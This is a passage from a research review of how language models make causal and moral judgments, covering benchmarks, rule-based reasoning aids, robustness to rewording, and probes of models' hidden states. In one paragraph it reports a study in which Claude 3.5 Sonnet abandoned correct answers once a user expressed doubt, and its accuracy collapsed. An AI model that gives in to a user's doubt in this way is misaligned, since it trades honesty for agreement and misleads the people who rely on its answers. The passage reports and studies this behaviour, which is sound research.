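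The researchers did not test people on the diagrams, but they guess that most people, and perhaps even philosophers, would struggle to match the better models.

Human answers might differ from the key for reasons other than difficulty. In the key, C is a full cause in the standard version of double prevention, but people tend to rate an accidental double preventer well below the productive cause. A model that followed the typical human pattern would readily name A but be less definite about C, and it would lose marks for this even if it had read the diagram correctly. Skow's answer would also be marked wrong, because he denies that Hugh caused the drowning.

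Asking what would have happened without C avoids this problem. Vervoort and Nikolaev asked Gemini 2.0 Flash such questions, using nine diagrams, and judged 20 of its 25 answers correct.

Rephrasing the nine prompts changed only a few answers from Gemini and o3-mini, and replacing the letters with invented words such as "Aness" changed none. Such words are unlikely to have appeared in the training data, so this is some evidence that the models were not simply recalling answers.

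With familiar stories, there is more reason to worry that a model is recalling the answer. GPT-4 was also asked about Hitchcock's story of the poisoned coffee, in which a second poisoner is standing by. It correctly named the first poisoner's act as the actual cause, but added that lawyers and philosophers often call this the "but-for" cause. The act was not a but-for cause, because the victim would have died without it. A grader who looked only at the verdict would miss this mistake. Many published texts discuss the case, so the model could have learned the verdict from them without working through the causal structure.

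### When the majority sets the key

BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of difficult tasks for language models, includes 187 questions about short stories from published experiments. Most ask whether one event caused another, and 46 ask whether somebody acted intentionally. The correct answer is whatever most participants in the original experiment said.

This answer key marks a response correct if it matches the majority's, however narrow the majority, so a question that split people 51 to 49 counts the same as one on which they all agreed. The average person scored only 69.6%, although the best scored 100%.

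Zhang, Cong and colleagues (2025), in *Synergizing Large Language Models and Theory for Human-like Causal Reasoning*, expanded these questions into a benchmark of 1,093. They removed flawed items and questions about intention, wrote 30 new questions, and had GPT-4o rewrite the stories in new settings.

One of the original stories shows how a sound causal argument can be marked wrong. Tom tells his gardeners, Alex and Benni, to use only one fertiliser, because mixing two can damage plants. Alex puts the right fertiliser in a blue can but tells Benni that it is in the green one, which holds a different chemical. Benni trusts him and uses the green can. The plants that receive both chemicals dry out. The question is whether Benni caused them to dry out.

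Claude 3.5 Sonnet's answer was yes, on the grounds that the plants would have survived if Benni had not used the green can. That answer is correct under the but-for test, and therefore also under the definition of actual cause that holds some facts fixed. But it is scored as wrong on the benchmark because most people answered no. They may have been unwilling to blame Benni for following instructions, much as Reuter and colleagues' participants were unwilling to name an innocent employee as the cause of the lost emails.

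### Adding a formal theory to the model

Zhang and colleagues also built a system, HCR-Reasoner, that combines a language model with theories of causation and findings from psychology. The model first lists the events in the story and their order. For each event, it then judges whether the outcome needed it, whether it was enough for the outcome, whether it was an actual cause, whether it broke a norm, and whether somebody knowingly did it despite a foreseeable bad result. A fixed set of rules turns these judgments into a yes or no:

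- **Necessary and sufficient:** The event is a cause.
- **Sufficient but not necessary, with a rival at a different time:** The earliest sufficient event is the cause. This is the rule for preemption.
- **Sufficient but not necessary, with a rival at the same time:** The event with the most responsibility is the cause, and events with equal responsibility are all causes. This is the rule for overdetermination.
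- **An actual cause, but not sufficient by itself:** The event is a cause if it broke a norm or somebody knowingly did it. Otherwise it is a cause only if it has more responsibility than every other event.
- **Neither sufficient nor an actual cause:** The event is not a cause.

Under these rules, Erik and Fay would both be causes if they were equally responsible, and Hugh would be a cause because he knowingly held the lifeguard back. Benni broke no norm he knew of and intended no damage, so the system compared his responsibility with that of others and answered no, as most people did.

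The preemption rule is less reliable, because it uses the order of events to decide which cause took effect. If Dan had served his slow poison before Carla served her fast one, the rule would pick Dan, unless the model had already ruled out his poison as the cause of death.

Comparisons of responsibility also depend heavily on the model's own judgment. For the gardeners, the model gave more responsibility to Alex's mistake because it came earlier. In a story about a man who slipped on a wet patch and broke a pipe, the model gave more responsibility to the slip because it came later.

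Zhang and colleagues published these results in 2025. The first two columns show scores averaged over ten runs on only the questions about causes in BIG-Bench Hard, and the last two show scores from a single run on the new benchmark.

| Model | Original questions, alone | With HCR-Reasoner | New benchmark, alone | With HCR-Reasoner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 62.5% | 74.6% | 63.8% | 71.8% |
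| GPT-4o | 54.9% | 70.5% | 58.7% | 68.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 67.2% | 72.6% | 63.7% | 70.5% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 66.5% | 69.9% | 63.5% | 67.6% |

A model that answered yes to every question in the new benchmark would score 53.8%. DeepSeek-R1, which reasons at length before answering, scored 57.1% alone and 69.7% with the system. Four people who answered 100 of the questions averaged 65.75%.

Most of the gain came from the fixed rules. When Claude 3.5 Sonnet judged all the factors and then chose an answer itself, it scored 60.9% on the new benchmark, lower than it did with no help. It reached 70.5% only when the rules determined the final answer. GPT-4o showed a similar pattern. These two models could make most of the judgments needed for a humanlike verdict but did not combine them as people do. Qwen2.5-72B, however, scored slightly higher when it chose the final answer itself.

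The gains on the new benchmark come partly from how it was made, because Zhang and colleagues used the same rules to check the answers to the rewritten questions, and every question passed. The original questions are a fairer test because their answers came from experiments, although the rules draw on some of the same research, including Reuter and colleagues' work on timing.

GPT-4 scored highest, but it did not use the theory most faithfully. When Zhang and colleagues estimated how much each factor contributed to accuracy, they found that GPT-4 depended heavily on whether an event was necessary and made little use of whether it was an actual cause, which they suspect is a shortcut. This shortcut would fail in cases of preemption, but the reported accuracy figures pool all the causal structures and so do not show whether GPT-4 did worse in those cases.

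### When the but-for test sets the key

Chang (2026), in *Diagnosing and Mitigating Sycophancy and Skepticism in LLM Causal Judgment*, tested models in 2025 and January 2026 on 454 short scenarios, each with a causal claim that the model should accept, reject or call unsettled.

In one of the benchmark's examples, somebody strikes a match, friction heats it, and it ignites. Claude 3.5 Haiku rejected the claim that striking the match caused it to light, on the grounds that oxygen and the absence of wind were necessary as well as the strike. *CausalT5k* (2026), the benchmark's larger successor, includes the same example and gives the correct answer as yes, because the match would not have lit without the strike. It attributes the model's error to having required a cause to be sufficient by itself.

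Haiku had already said that the strike was necessary, so it had understood the structure. It was marked wrong because it used a stricter notion of "cause". Claude 3.5 Sonnet did the opposite on the gardeners question, where it was marked wrong for treating a necessary act as a cause.

In this part of Chang's test, Haiku accepted 40% of the valid claims, Claude 3.5 Sonnet accepted 60%, GPT-5.2 accepted 90%, and GPT-4-Turbo accepted all of them. Every model rejected at least 96% of the invalid claims, so Haiku would have scored at least 96% if the test had counted only those.

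Preemption makes up about 5% of the scenarios, or roughly 23 items. In Chang's example, a worker puts out a warehouse fire before the smoke reaches the sprinkler system. The question is whether the sprinklers prevented the damage, and the correct answer is no, because they never switched on.

The sprinklers are in the same position as Ben. The outcome rule, the but-for test and the actual-cause rule all clear him, so a right answer about the sprinklers cannot show which rule a model follows. Asking whether the worker prevented the damage would be more informative. If the sprinklers would have put the fire out in time, the worker prevented the damage under the actual-cause rule but not under the but-for test. Chang's scores combine the preemption items with the rest.

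Preemption falls partly within the hardest group of questions, which ask what would have happened otherwise. On these questions, GPT-5.2 rejected only 20% of the invalid claims, while the older GPT-4-Turbo rejected 75%. Chang attributes this to hedging and reports that GPT-5.2 called 92% of the claims unsettled. But the paper's breakdown of errors classes only 15% of GPT-5.2's answers as excessive hedging and 59.5% as correct. These figures are hard to reconcile, so the apparent decline from GPT-4-Turbo to GPT-5.2 needs confirmation.

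Some models abandon correct answers when a user expresses doubt. In a separate set of 304 questions about the effects of interventions, Chang told each model that its answer might not be accurate and asked it to think again, without changing the scenario. Claude 3.5 Sonnet's accuracy fell from 96.7% to 27.3%, while GPT-5.2's fell only from 87.8% to 84.5%.

### Stated structure or background knowledge

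A model can also reach a causal verdict by recognising a familiar topic rather than reasoning about the stated causal structure. To separate the two, researchers have used a simpler arrangement in which two independent causes can each produce the same effect. They ask the model how likely one of these events is given the others, not who caused what.

In one example, people learn that high urbanisation and low interest in religion each cause high social mobility. If mobility is high, learning that urbanisation is also high should make low interest in religion seem less likely, because urbanisation already explains the mobility. Psychologists call this "explaining away", and people do less of it than they should.

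In *Do Large Language Models Reason Causally Like Us?*, Dettki, Lake and colleagues (2025) gave such questions to GPT-3.5, GPT-4o, Claude 3 Opus and Gemini Pro. Although the questions had the same structure in sociology, economics and weather, the models' answers varied more between subjects than people's did, which suggests that the models drew more on what they had learned about each subject. GPT-4o and Claude explained away more strongly than people did, while GPT-3.5 and Gemini Pro instead treated one cause as evidence for the other.

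Newer models followed the stated structure more closely. Dettki, Wu and Rehder (2026), in *Do LLMs Share Human-Like Biases?*, compared more than 20 models with 48 students on 11 questions of this kind and found no significant differences between subjects for any model. They also replaced the meaningful names with random strings of characters and added irrelevant text to the prompts. Gemini 2.5 Pro's pattern of answers hardly changed, while the answers of smaller and older models changed more. Reasoning step by step made many of them more consistent.

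The same study found that most models treated the stated causes as close to sufficient, whereas people allowed more for unmentioned causes. If a story says that Ben would have poisoned the coffee as a backup, a person may still suspect that he would have lost his nerve, while a model may take the backup as certain. They could then judge Anna differently even if both reasoned counterfactually. Dettki and colleagues did not test such stories, and they note that their prompts did not tell people or models whether to consider unmentioned causes.

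Wording can still mislead models when the structure is less explicit. In research that Zhao and colleagues review, GPT models tended to find causal relations between events where none existed. This may be because texts often mark causes with phrases such as "lead to" and "therefore" but seldom say that two events are unrelated. Qwen models, by contrast, often answered that there was too little information when the text contained enough.

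The purpose of the question can also change the answer, even for models released in 2026. *When Helpfulness Overrides Causal Caution* (2026) presented the same statistical relationships in either an academic question or a request for practical advice. The table shows how often each model withheld a causal conclusion and explained why.

| Model | Academic question | Practical advice |
|---|---|---|
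| GPT 5.5 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 100% | 18.3% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 100% | 16.7% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.7% | 6.7% |

The academic answers show that the models could recognise the problem. They may have left it out in the other setting because they inferred that someone seeking advice wants a recommendation more than an explanation of statistics. Either way, a model's answer about causes in one setting doesn't reliably predict its answer in another, even when the evidence is identical.

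## Comparisons of models' and people's judgments on controlled stories

Researchers can give a model the vignettes that psychologists gave to people and check whether the same details change both sets of answers. This comparison doesn't require a correct answer about whether an act was permissible, on which people and moral theories disagree. Two studies, from 2023 and 2024, made this comparison with details that included whether a harm would have happened anyway. They tested models that are now several generations old, so their results are weak evidence about current systems.

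### Agreement on 206 stories

*MoCa* (Nie, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) collected 144 stories about causes from 20 published papers and 62 moral dilemmas from four more. For each story, 25 people answered yes or no to whether someone or something caused the outcome or, in the dilemmas, whether the protagonist's conduct was permissible.

The researchers sorted the stories into three classes. A story counted as "yes" if more than 60% of people said yes, as "no" if fewer than 40% did, and as ambiguous otherwise. They classified the models' answers the same way, using the probability a model assigned to "yes". They could not get probabilities from chat models such as GPT-4, so they had those models answer yes, no or "not sure", and counted "not sure" as ambiguous. Agreement is the percentage of stories for which a model's answer and the participants' answers fell in the same class.

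GPT-4 had the highest agreement with people of any model, but it scored only 43.1% on the causal stories and 41.9% on the moral ones. Answering "no" every time would have scored 34.7% on the causal stories, since 50 of them were "no" stories. Answering "not sure" every time would have scored 46.8% on the moral stories, since 29 of them were ambiguous, and that is higher than GPT-4's score.

Stories that divided people therefore explain part of the low agreement. Nie and colleagues also reported a measure that excludes those stories. It is the chance that a model favors "yes" more strongly on a randomly chosen "yes" story than on a randomly chosen "no" story, so guessing scores 0.5. GPT-4 scored 0.74 on the moral stories but only 0.61 on the causal ones.

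GPT-4's disagreements with people do not seem to come mainly from misreading the stories. Nie and colleagues asked each model to explain 20 of its answers that differed from people's. GPT-4 got the facts of the story right every time, while a much smaller model, text-curie-001, got them wrong in 11 of the 20. From this small sample, they concluded that the larger models followed fixed moral principles, usually against intervening, while people paid more attention to the circumstances.

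### How much each detail matters

Overall agreement cannot show which details a model responds to. For that, the researchers estimated an average marginal component effect for each feature of the stories:

Effect = average rate of "yes" in stories with the feature − average rate of "yes" in stories with its opposite

Suppose people call the act permissible 60% of the time when the harm is inevitable and 45% of the time when it is avoidable. The effect of inevitability is then 0.60 − 0.45 = 0.15. An effect of zero means the feature makes no difference on average.

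In one dilemma with an inevitable harm, a teenager is about to set off a bomb that would kill him and everyone else in a building. The protagonist can save the others by killing him first. This is early preemption, because killing the teenager stops the explosion that would otherwise have killed him. He is in much the same position as Anna's uncle, except that he is also the source of the danger.

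ChatGPT, Claude-v1 and GPT-4 all judged harmful acts much more permissible when the harm was inevitable, and did so more strongly than any other model tested. Changing the prompt style had little effect on this tendency. This suggests that these models used information about what would have happened otherwise.

However, the stories with inevitable harm could also differ from those with avoidable harm in other ways, such as who was at risk or whether the protagonist had to use physical force. The estimate is reliable only if these differences balance out, and Nie and colleagues acknowledge that their choice of stories may have biased the estimate.

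Another test measured whether a model could recognise inevitability when asked about it directly. Human annotators picked out the relevant passage, and GPT-3.5 (text-davinci-002) labelled the harm avoidable or inevitable. It was right 72.1% of the time, compared with 54.2% for always choosing the more common label. Even when given the right passage, the model often misjudged whether the harm would have happened anyway.

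### When either person's act is enough

MoCa's stories also differed in causal structure. In some, every event was necessary for the outcome, and in others any one event was enough. Nie and colleagues focus on other causal features in their written findings, but a study from the same period tested causal structure with matched stories.

In *Exploring the psychology of LLMs' Moral and Legal Reasoning*, Almeida, Nunes and colleagues (2023) used four models to repeat an experiment by Thomas Icard and colleagues. In one story, a boss tells Suzy to arrive at nine and tells Billy to stay away. Both turn up at nine and set off a motion detector. It takes two people to trigger the detector in one version of the story and only one in the other.

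When it takes two people to set off the detector, participants rate Billy as more of a cause if he was forbidden to come than if he was allowed to. When one person is enough, they rate him as less of a cause if he was forbidden. Icard and colleagues suggest this happens because a broken rule makes people imagine the rule being kept. If Billy had stayed away, only the one-person detector would have gone off.

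When both people were necessary for the outcome, all four models rated the rule-breaker as more of a cause. The table shows the effect of breaking the rule, in standard deviations, when either person was enough. A positive number means that breaking the rule made the person seem more of a cause.

| Model | Effect of breaking the rule | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | +1.20 | 0.58 to 1.82 |
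| Gemini Pro | +0.71 | 0.08 to 1.35 |
| Llama 2 Chat 70b | −0.33 | −0.91 to 0.26 |
| Claude 2.1 | −0.48 | −1.44 to 0.19 |

GPT-4's and Gemini Pro's ratings shifted in the opposite direction from people's. The structure did affect GPT-4's ratings, because breaking the rule raised them by less in this version than when both people were necessary. But GPT-4 still rated a forbidden act as more of a cause than a permitted one, even though the act had made no difference. Claude's and Llama's ratings shifted in the same direction as people's, though their intervals include zero.

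GPT-4's ratings still had the highest correlation with people's across all the versions, at 0.68. A model's ratings can therefore be similar to people's overall but shift in the wrong direction in response to the detail that distinguishes a counterfactual judgment from a reaction to wrongdoing.

### Renovating the park

Fränken, Gandhi and colleagues (2024), in *Procedural Dilemma Generation for Evaluating Moral Reasoning in Humans and Language Models*, designed stories in which they could change the counterfactual and keep nearly everything else the same. They started with a causal graph, a diagram whose arrows show which events bring about which others, and varied three things:

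- whether the harm is a means to a good result or a side effect of it
- whether the harm is avoidable or inevitable
- whether the agent acts or fails to stop somebody else from acting

GPT-4 then filled in the people, places and events. The resulting benchmark, OffTheRails, has 50 scenarios in eight versions each, or 400 stories. The researchers tested people and models on ten of the scenarios.

In one scenario, an architect called Noor can renovate a city park. The work will improve the park's facilities, but it requires closing a much-loved space for a while, which will inconvenience and disappoint residents. The two versions differ in one sentence:

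- **Avoidable:** If Noor does not renovate the park, the closure and disappointment "would not happen".
- **Inevitable:** If Noor does not renovate the park, they "would still happen because of a city mandate for construction".

Noor renovates the park in both versions and the residents suffer the same loss, so the verdict on her under the outcome rule is the same. Under the but-for test, her renovation makes a difference only in the avoidable version. Under the actual-cause rule, she is a cause of the closure in both versions if the city would have acted only if she hadn't, just as Anna causes her uncle's death whether or not Ben is standing by.

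A hundred people each read 16 stories and rated whether the agent's conduct was permissible and whether the agent intended the harm. The table gives the difference between the two versions, with 95% intervals in brackets. A negative number means ratings were lower for the version named first.

| Comparison | Permissibility | Intention |
|---|---|---|
| Avoidable minus inevitable | −0.24 (−0.31 to −0.18) | 0.33 (0.25 to 0.41) |
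| Means minus side effect | −0.09 (−0.16 to −0.03) | 0.19 (0.11 to 0.27) |
| Acting minus failing to prevent | 0.08 (0.02 to 0.15) | 0.03 (−0.06 to 0.11) |

Avoidability had the largest effect on ratings of both permissibility and intention. People judged avoidable harms less permissible and were more likely to think the agent had intended them.

Fränken and colleagues expected people to judge acting as less permissible than failing to prevent harm, but people judged it slightly more permissible. They report no credible effect for this comparison, although the interval excludes zero. The way they wrote the omission stories may explain the result. Noor's omission is letting a colleague renovate the park, and people may feel differently about failing to stop a colleague than about failing to stop a runaway trolley.

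The researchers collected 20 answers per story from GPT-4 and five from Claude 2.1. Both models gave lower permissibility ratings and higher intention ratings when the harm was avoidable, and also when it was a means to an end. Neither model distinguished clearly between causing harm by acting and failing to prevent it. The permissibility ratings are more informative than the intention ratings, because the models often answered the intention question with a neutral score or the lowest possible score.

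### A sentence that supplies the counterfactual

GPT-4 and Claude changed their ratings even though Noor's act and the residents' loss stayed the same. The ratings fit a comparison with what would have happened otherwise. In the inevitable version, residents lose the park for a while whatever Noor does, and her renovation at least gives them better facilities. A rule that considers only the outcome cannot explain the change in ratings, and neither can a rule that considers only whether her renovation caused the closure.

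The models did not have to work out this comparison, though, because every inevitable version states that the harm "would still happen". A model that had learned to associate that phrase with milder verdicts would produce the same pattern without connecting the mandate, the renovation and the closure. People could take the same shortcut, so their ratings do not rule it out either.

Another problem is that the mandate in Noor's story suggests that the authorities approve of the work, which might lead a model to find her renovation more permissible whether or not the closure was inevitable.

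GPT-4 also wrote the material on which Fränken and colleagues later tested it, and it had trouble with causal structure. When they asked it to write the means and side-effect versions together, it could not reliably keep them distinct, so they requested each one separately.

A better test would state the facts and leave readers to infer that the park would close anyway. The story could mention that council workers will dig up the park on Monday if nobody has started work by then. A control version could keep the phrase "would still happen" but apply it to something irrelevant, such as a concert across town that would go ahead without the renovation. If a model's ratings also rose in the control version, the phrase would be causing the increase. If they rose only when the workers were due, the model would have had to infer that the closure was inevitable.

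No study published in 2026 appears to have repeated OffTheRails in this way. *Moral Safety in LLMs* (2026) comes closest. It compared models' decisions on about 100 dilemmas with and without the consequences written out. Claude Sonnet 4.6 made the same decision in both conditions 84.0% of the time, and DeepSeek-V3.2 87.8%. These models could evidently reach most of their decisions without a list of consequences. But the comparison did not vary whether the harm would have happened anyway.

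*On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (Sauter and Schirmer, 2026) tested 22 models on dilemmas in which helping someone means breaking a moral rule. In one, killing a gang's leader is the only way to save hostages. Some versions stated the benefit of breaking the rule without changing the events, for example by adding that it would "prevent greater loss of life". Others described the victims' suffering vividly or replaced strangers with the decision-maker's family.

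Most of these changes made models 5 to 15 percentage points more likely to choose the rule-breaking act, and spelling out the benefit had the largest average effect. Stating a consequence that the basic story already implies can therefore change a model's verdict. The phrase "would still happen" could work the same way, by drawing attention to a fact the model would otherwise have given less weight.

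People respond to such emphasis too. In a survey of 132 people on 20 of the dilemmas, involving the decision-maker's family raised the rate of rule-breaking choices by 12.2 points, describing suffering vividly raised it by 10.5, and stating the benefits raised it by 8.3. Sauter and Schirmer also found that a model's agreement with people on the basic dilemmas did not predict whether the same changes would affect it. GPT-4o-mini agreed with people on 65% of the basic dilemmas and an older Mistral-based model on 35%, yet the older model's shifts were closer to people's for stated benefits and vivid suffering.

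### Counterfactuals that models had to calculate

In *Language models assign responsibility based on actual rather than counterfactual contributions*, Xiang, Bigelow and colleagues left models to work out the counterfactual themselves, although in a game in which no one is harmed. Two contestants try to lift a box together. Each has a strength, the most force they could exert, and an effort, the fraction of that strength they use. Force is strength multiplied by effort, and the pair succeed if their combined force is at least the weight of the box.

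Suppose the box weighs 6 and the contestants are Ida and Karl. Each exerts a force of 2, so they fail.

| Contestant | Strength | Effort | Force | Chance that trying harder would have lifted the box |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ida | 4 | 50% | 2 | 2% |
| Karl | 8 | 25% | 2 | 68% |

The last column follows one of the theories the researchers tested. It shows how often the pair would have succeeded across all higher levels of one person's effort, in steps of one percentage point, with the partner's force unchanged. They would have lifted the box at only one of Ida's 50 higher levels (100%), but at 51 of Karl's 75 (50% and above). Karl therefore deserves much more blame than Ida if blame depends on what each could have changed, but the same amount if it depends on force.

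In cases like this, people blamed the stronger contestant, who made less effort. GPT-4o-mini, GPT-4o and GPT-4 blamed both about equally. Across all 55 combinations of strength, effort and weight, force was the best single explanation of the models' answers. When pairs failed, force correlated at 0.71 with the blame GPT-4 assigned. The blame people assigned correlated best with a combination of actual effort and the counterfactual calculation, at 0.92.

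When pairs succeeded, GPT-4's ratings of credit correlated at 0.90 with people's, although it seems to have used a different method to reach them. Contestants who try harder usually also exert more force, so the two methods often give the same answer.

Xiang and colleagues suggest that the models may have been unable to do the counterfactual reasoning, or may not have treated it as relevant. Having to reply with a single number probably made the reasoning harder, because the models could not write out any working. A model that can reason at length might work through the counterfactual and still decide that credit should depend on force. To separate the two explanations, researchers could ask a model first whether Karl would have succeeded by trying harder, and then how much he is to blame.

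This result differs from OffTheRails, where GPT-4 responded to a counterfactual that the story stated outright. The tasks are too different to compare directly, since OffTheRails concerns permission to cause harm and this one concerns credit and blame in a game. But the difference is what we would expect if these older models used counterfactuals more readily when they were stated.

### Outcomes still affect the verdict

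Models that respond to counterfactuals may also take outcomes into account. When two drivers are equally drunk and only one hits a pedestrian, people often judge that driver more harshly, partly because the accident makes the danger seem greater in hindsight.

Almeida and colleagues gave models stories that ended either badly or without incident. The models estimated the risk before learning the ending, then judged the agent afterwards. GPT-4, Claude 2.1 and Llama 2 all gave higher ratings of risk, recklessness, negligence, blame and punishment when the story ended badly. The largest difference among people was 0.83 standard deviations, while these models' differences ranged from 1.43 to 5.97. Part of the gap arises because models' answers vary less than people's, so the same difference in ratings equals more standard deviations.

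When GPT-4 saw both endings together, its ratings of risk, recklessness and negligence no longer differed between them. It still assigned more blame and punishment after the bad ending, as people did. The effect of an outcome on a model's judgments can therefore depend on whether the model sees both endings, so a test that presents only one version of Noor's story at a time could give different results.

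### Verdicts that change with the telling

Rewording a story can change a model's verdict as much as adding a new fact can. In *The Fragility Of Moral Judgment In Large Language Models*, van Nuenen and Sachdeva (2026) took 2,939 personal dilemmas from a Reddit forum where people ask whether they behaved badly. They rewrote each one in several ways meant to preserve the central conflict, and asked GPT-4.1, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, DeepSeek V3 and Qwen2.5-72B who was at fault.

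| Change | Verdicts that changed |
|---|---|
| Small edit, such as a different time of day | 7.5% |
| A persuasive line, such as "Everyone I talked to says I did the right thing" | 10.8% |
| Retelling from a different point of view | 24.3% |
| Asking for the explanation before the verdict | 22.8% |
| Moving the instructions to the system prompt, a separate message that sets up the task | 22.5% |

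When the researchers repeated the original question three times, the models gave inconsistent answers on 8.3% of dilemmas, so small edits had no detectable effect beyond ordinary variation. Changing the point of view had a clear effect, and third-person retellings changed the most verdicts (27.3%).

The low figure for small edits makes experiments like OffTheRails more trustworthy, since their versions differ by a sentence. If changing one sentence about the city's plans alters a model's ratings consistently across scenarios, random sensitivity to wording is unlikely to explain it. The other figures are a reason not to rely on a single format, because a model might excuse Noor when the story is in the third person and blame her when she tells it herself.

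Verdicts were least stable when the model had originally blamed nobody, changing 54.0% of the time, compared with 8.9% when it had originally blamed only the other person. Verdicts on cases like Anna's or Dan's, where several views of blame are plausible, may therefore be especially unstable, though van Nuenen and Sachdeva did not test any such cases. Four models that reason at length still changed 19.4% of their verdicts in a similar test of different question formats.

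Oh and Demberg (2025), in *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements*, found that models' answers changed when the option labels changed from "Case 1" and "Case 2" to "(A)" and "(B)". They argue that such biases undermine conclusions from earlier comparisons between models and people.

Models' moral judgments may be easier to sway than their causal ones. When Nie and colleagues had GPT-3.5 answer as various invented characters, its agreement with human participants varied by up to 18.6 points across characters on the moral stories, but by only about 5 points on the causal stories.

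### A preference for doing nothing

Some models also favour inaction. Cheung, Maier and Lieder (2025), in *Large Language Models Amplify Human Biases in Moral Decision-Making*, compared models with a representative sample of 285 Americans on 22 dilemmas. In dilemmas that set the greater good against a moral rule, models showed a stronger omission bias than people, usually endorsing doing nothing over acting. A second study, with 490 people, found the same bias. PsyPost's *New research reveals hidden biases in AI's moral advice* reports that the bias persisted in more realistic dilemmas.

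Neither the outcome rule nor the but-for test explains a general preference for inaction. If someone can save five people by an act that kills one, doing nothing leads to the worse outcome, and the five would have lived if the person had acted. A model that advises against acting must be responding to something else, such as a rule against killing.

OffTheRails found no such preference, but its participants and models judged whether something an agent had already done was permissible, and its "inaction" meant letting a colleague go ahead. Cheung, Maier and Lieder, by contrast, studied choices in which acting would break a moral rule for the sake of a greater good.

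In their second study, every model except GPT-4o also tended to answer "no" in moral dilemmas, even when rephrasing the question reversed what "no" meant. People did not show this bias. A model with the bias could answer "no" both when asked whether to pull a lever and when asked whether to leave it alone.

The bias toward "no" is a problem for any study that uses yes-or-no questions about permissibility. People clearly favored "yes" in 23 of MoCa's moral stories and "no" in ten. A model with this bias would disagree with people on many of these stories even if it had understood every counterfactual.

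## Evidence from models' internal representations

A model's tendency to answer "no", or its sensitivity to wording, can hide how it understood a story. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by examining the numbers the model computes while producing its answer. Two studies from late 2026 do this for judgments of blame and morality.

### Reading and changing a hidden state

A language model processes text in layers. Each layer produces a long list of numbers, called the hidden state, for every word or part of a word. Later layers work from these numbers, and the last layer's numbers determine the next word.

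A linear probe is a simple formula that reads a property from a hidden state. Suppose researchers want to know whether a model registers that a character knew about a danger. They run the model on many stories, label each one "knew" or "did not know", and record the hidden state h at the same point in each. A standard statistical procedure then finds a set of weights w and a constant b for this formula:

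score = w · h + b

The procedure chooses a formula whose score is usually above zero for "knew" stories and below zero for "did not know" stories. If the formula also sorts new stories correctly, the property is decodable.

A property that a probe can decode from a model's activations may not affect the model's answer. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, warns that a probe may detect something correlated with the property instead, and that later layers may never use what the probe finds.

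Researchers test whether the model uses the information by changing the hidden state while the model is running. They can push the state towards "knew" by adding a multiple of w, remove its component along w, or replace it with the hidden state from another version of the story. If this changes the answer more than a random change of the same size does, the information probably affects the answer.

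Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026), in *Decodability is Not Causality*, show that features that matter to a probe can have little effect on the model's output. They took a probe for whether a statement is true and split the model's hidden state into thousands of features. Removing features that mattered to both the probe and the model's output changed up to 27% of the model's true-or-false answers. Removing the same number of features that mattered mainly to the probe changed 6%, and removing random ones changed 1%.

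A failed probe is not conclusive either. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) found that, in image models that count objects, copying certain parts of the hidden state from one image to another changed the model's count, even though probes could recover little about the count from those parts.

A model's internal representations can also contain information that its answer does not express. Ding and Zhang (2026), in *Causal Tongue-Tie*, asked eight open models about imaginary worlds that contradict common sense, such as one in which smoking prevents lung cancer. A probe trained only on ordinary questions recovered the evidence-supported answer at least 96.9% of the time, while the models' yes-or-no answers were right only 35% to 52.5% of the time.

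Pushing the hidden state along the probe's direction did not reliably correct the answers. Copying in the whole hidden state from a matched ordinary question corrected 57% of one model's errors, but this may just have carried over the other question's answer. The questions were also about general causes, not who caused a particular death. Still, a wrong verdict about Anna would not prove that a model had failed to represent Ben.

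### Probing for the ingredients of blame

The broadest study of blame is *Examining Social Attribution in LLM Reasoning* (Yu, Kong and colleagues, October 2026). Its benchmark combines constructed stories about eight types of event, such as a drowning or a traffic accident, with rewritten posts from a Reddit forum. Each question is about how responsible or how blameworthy one character is, with four possible answers from "no" to "high". Two psychology experts independently answered 8,800 questions, and the researchers kept the 7,639 on which the experts agreed. This gives a clear answer key but removes many disputed cases.

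Of the 32 models tested, Grok-4.3 matched the experts most often, on an average of 58.0% of questions across responsibility and blame. The nine models accessed through companies' own services averaged 54.5% on responsibility. The other 23, which the researchers ran themselves, averaged 38.6%, slightly less than the 40.9% that always choosing the most common label would score.

In one story, a general orders an artillery strike during an exercise and lets a platoon leader choose between two abandoned buildings. The general does not know that workers are cleaning inside building A. The platoon leader knows but orders a strike on A anyway, and a soldier who also knows carries it out, injuring the workers.

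Assuming nobody would have replaced the soldier, the injuries would not have happened if the general had ordered no strike, the platoon leader had chosen building B, or the soldier had refused. The but-for test therefore gives the same result for all three people, so a model needs other information to distinguish them, such as what each knew and how free each was to act.

Yu and colleagues probed for five such factors:

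- **Intention:** whether the person deliberately performed the act, even without intending the harm
- **Voluntariness:** whether the person acted freely, not under orders or pressure
- **Foreknowledge:** whether the person knew, or should have foreseen, what would happen
- **Controllability:** whether the person had the practical means to prevent the outcome
- **Obligation:** whether the person had a duty to prevent it

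They trained the probes on five open models with one to eight billion parameters, which is small by current standards. For the constructed stories, they trained each probe on seven types of event and tested it on the eighth, so a probe tested on military strikes had none in its training data.

Intention and obligation were the easiest to decode, with accuracy approaching 90% in the three larger models, compared with 50% for guessing. These figures also include the Reddit stories, which the researchers split at random, so they do not measure performance only on unseen types of event. Foreknowledge was harder to decode, and results for voluntariness and controllability varied more between models.

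Probes trained on shuffled labels stayed close to chance, so the procedure does not find patterns in just any labels. The probes trained on the real labels generally did better than probes given only 64 random combinations of the hidden state's numbers. At most layers of the three larger models, they also outperformed a classifier given only the story's text. That advantage was less consistent in the two smallest models, where surface wording may explain more of the result.

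Yu and colleagues then pushed the hidden state along each probe's direction just before the model answered. Strengthening a factor should raise the responsibility or blame the model assigns, and weakening it should lower them. They counted an effect only if the answers to more than half of the questions shifted as predicted, compared with no push, a random push and a push learned from shuffled labels.

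About 60% of the way through the layers, 33 of the 50 combinations of model, factor and question type passed the test. Intention and obligation passed in all five models for both responsibility and blame. Controllability passed least often, and its passes were at isolated layers. The test is demanding, so a model that fails it for a factor may still use that factor, but these results provide little evidence that controllability consistently affects the models' verdicts.

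### Could have prevented it, or made a difference

Of the five factors, controllability is the closest to a counterfactual, because it is about whether the person could have brought about a different outcome. Dependence is narrower, because it concerns only the act the person actually performed.

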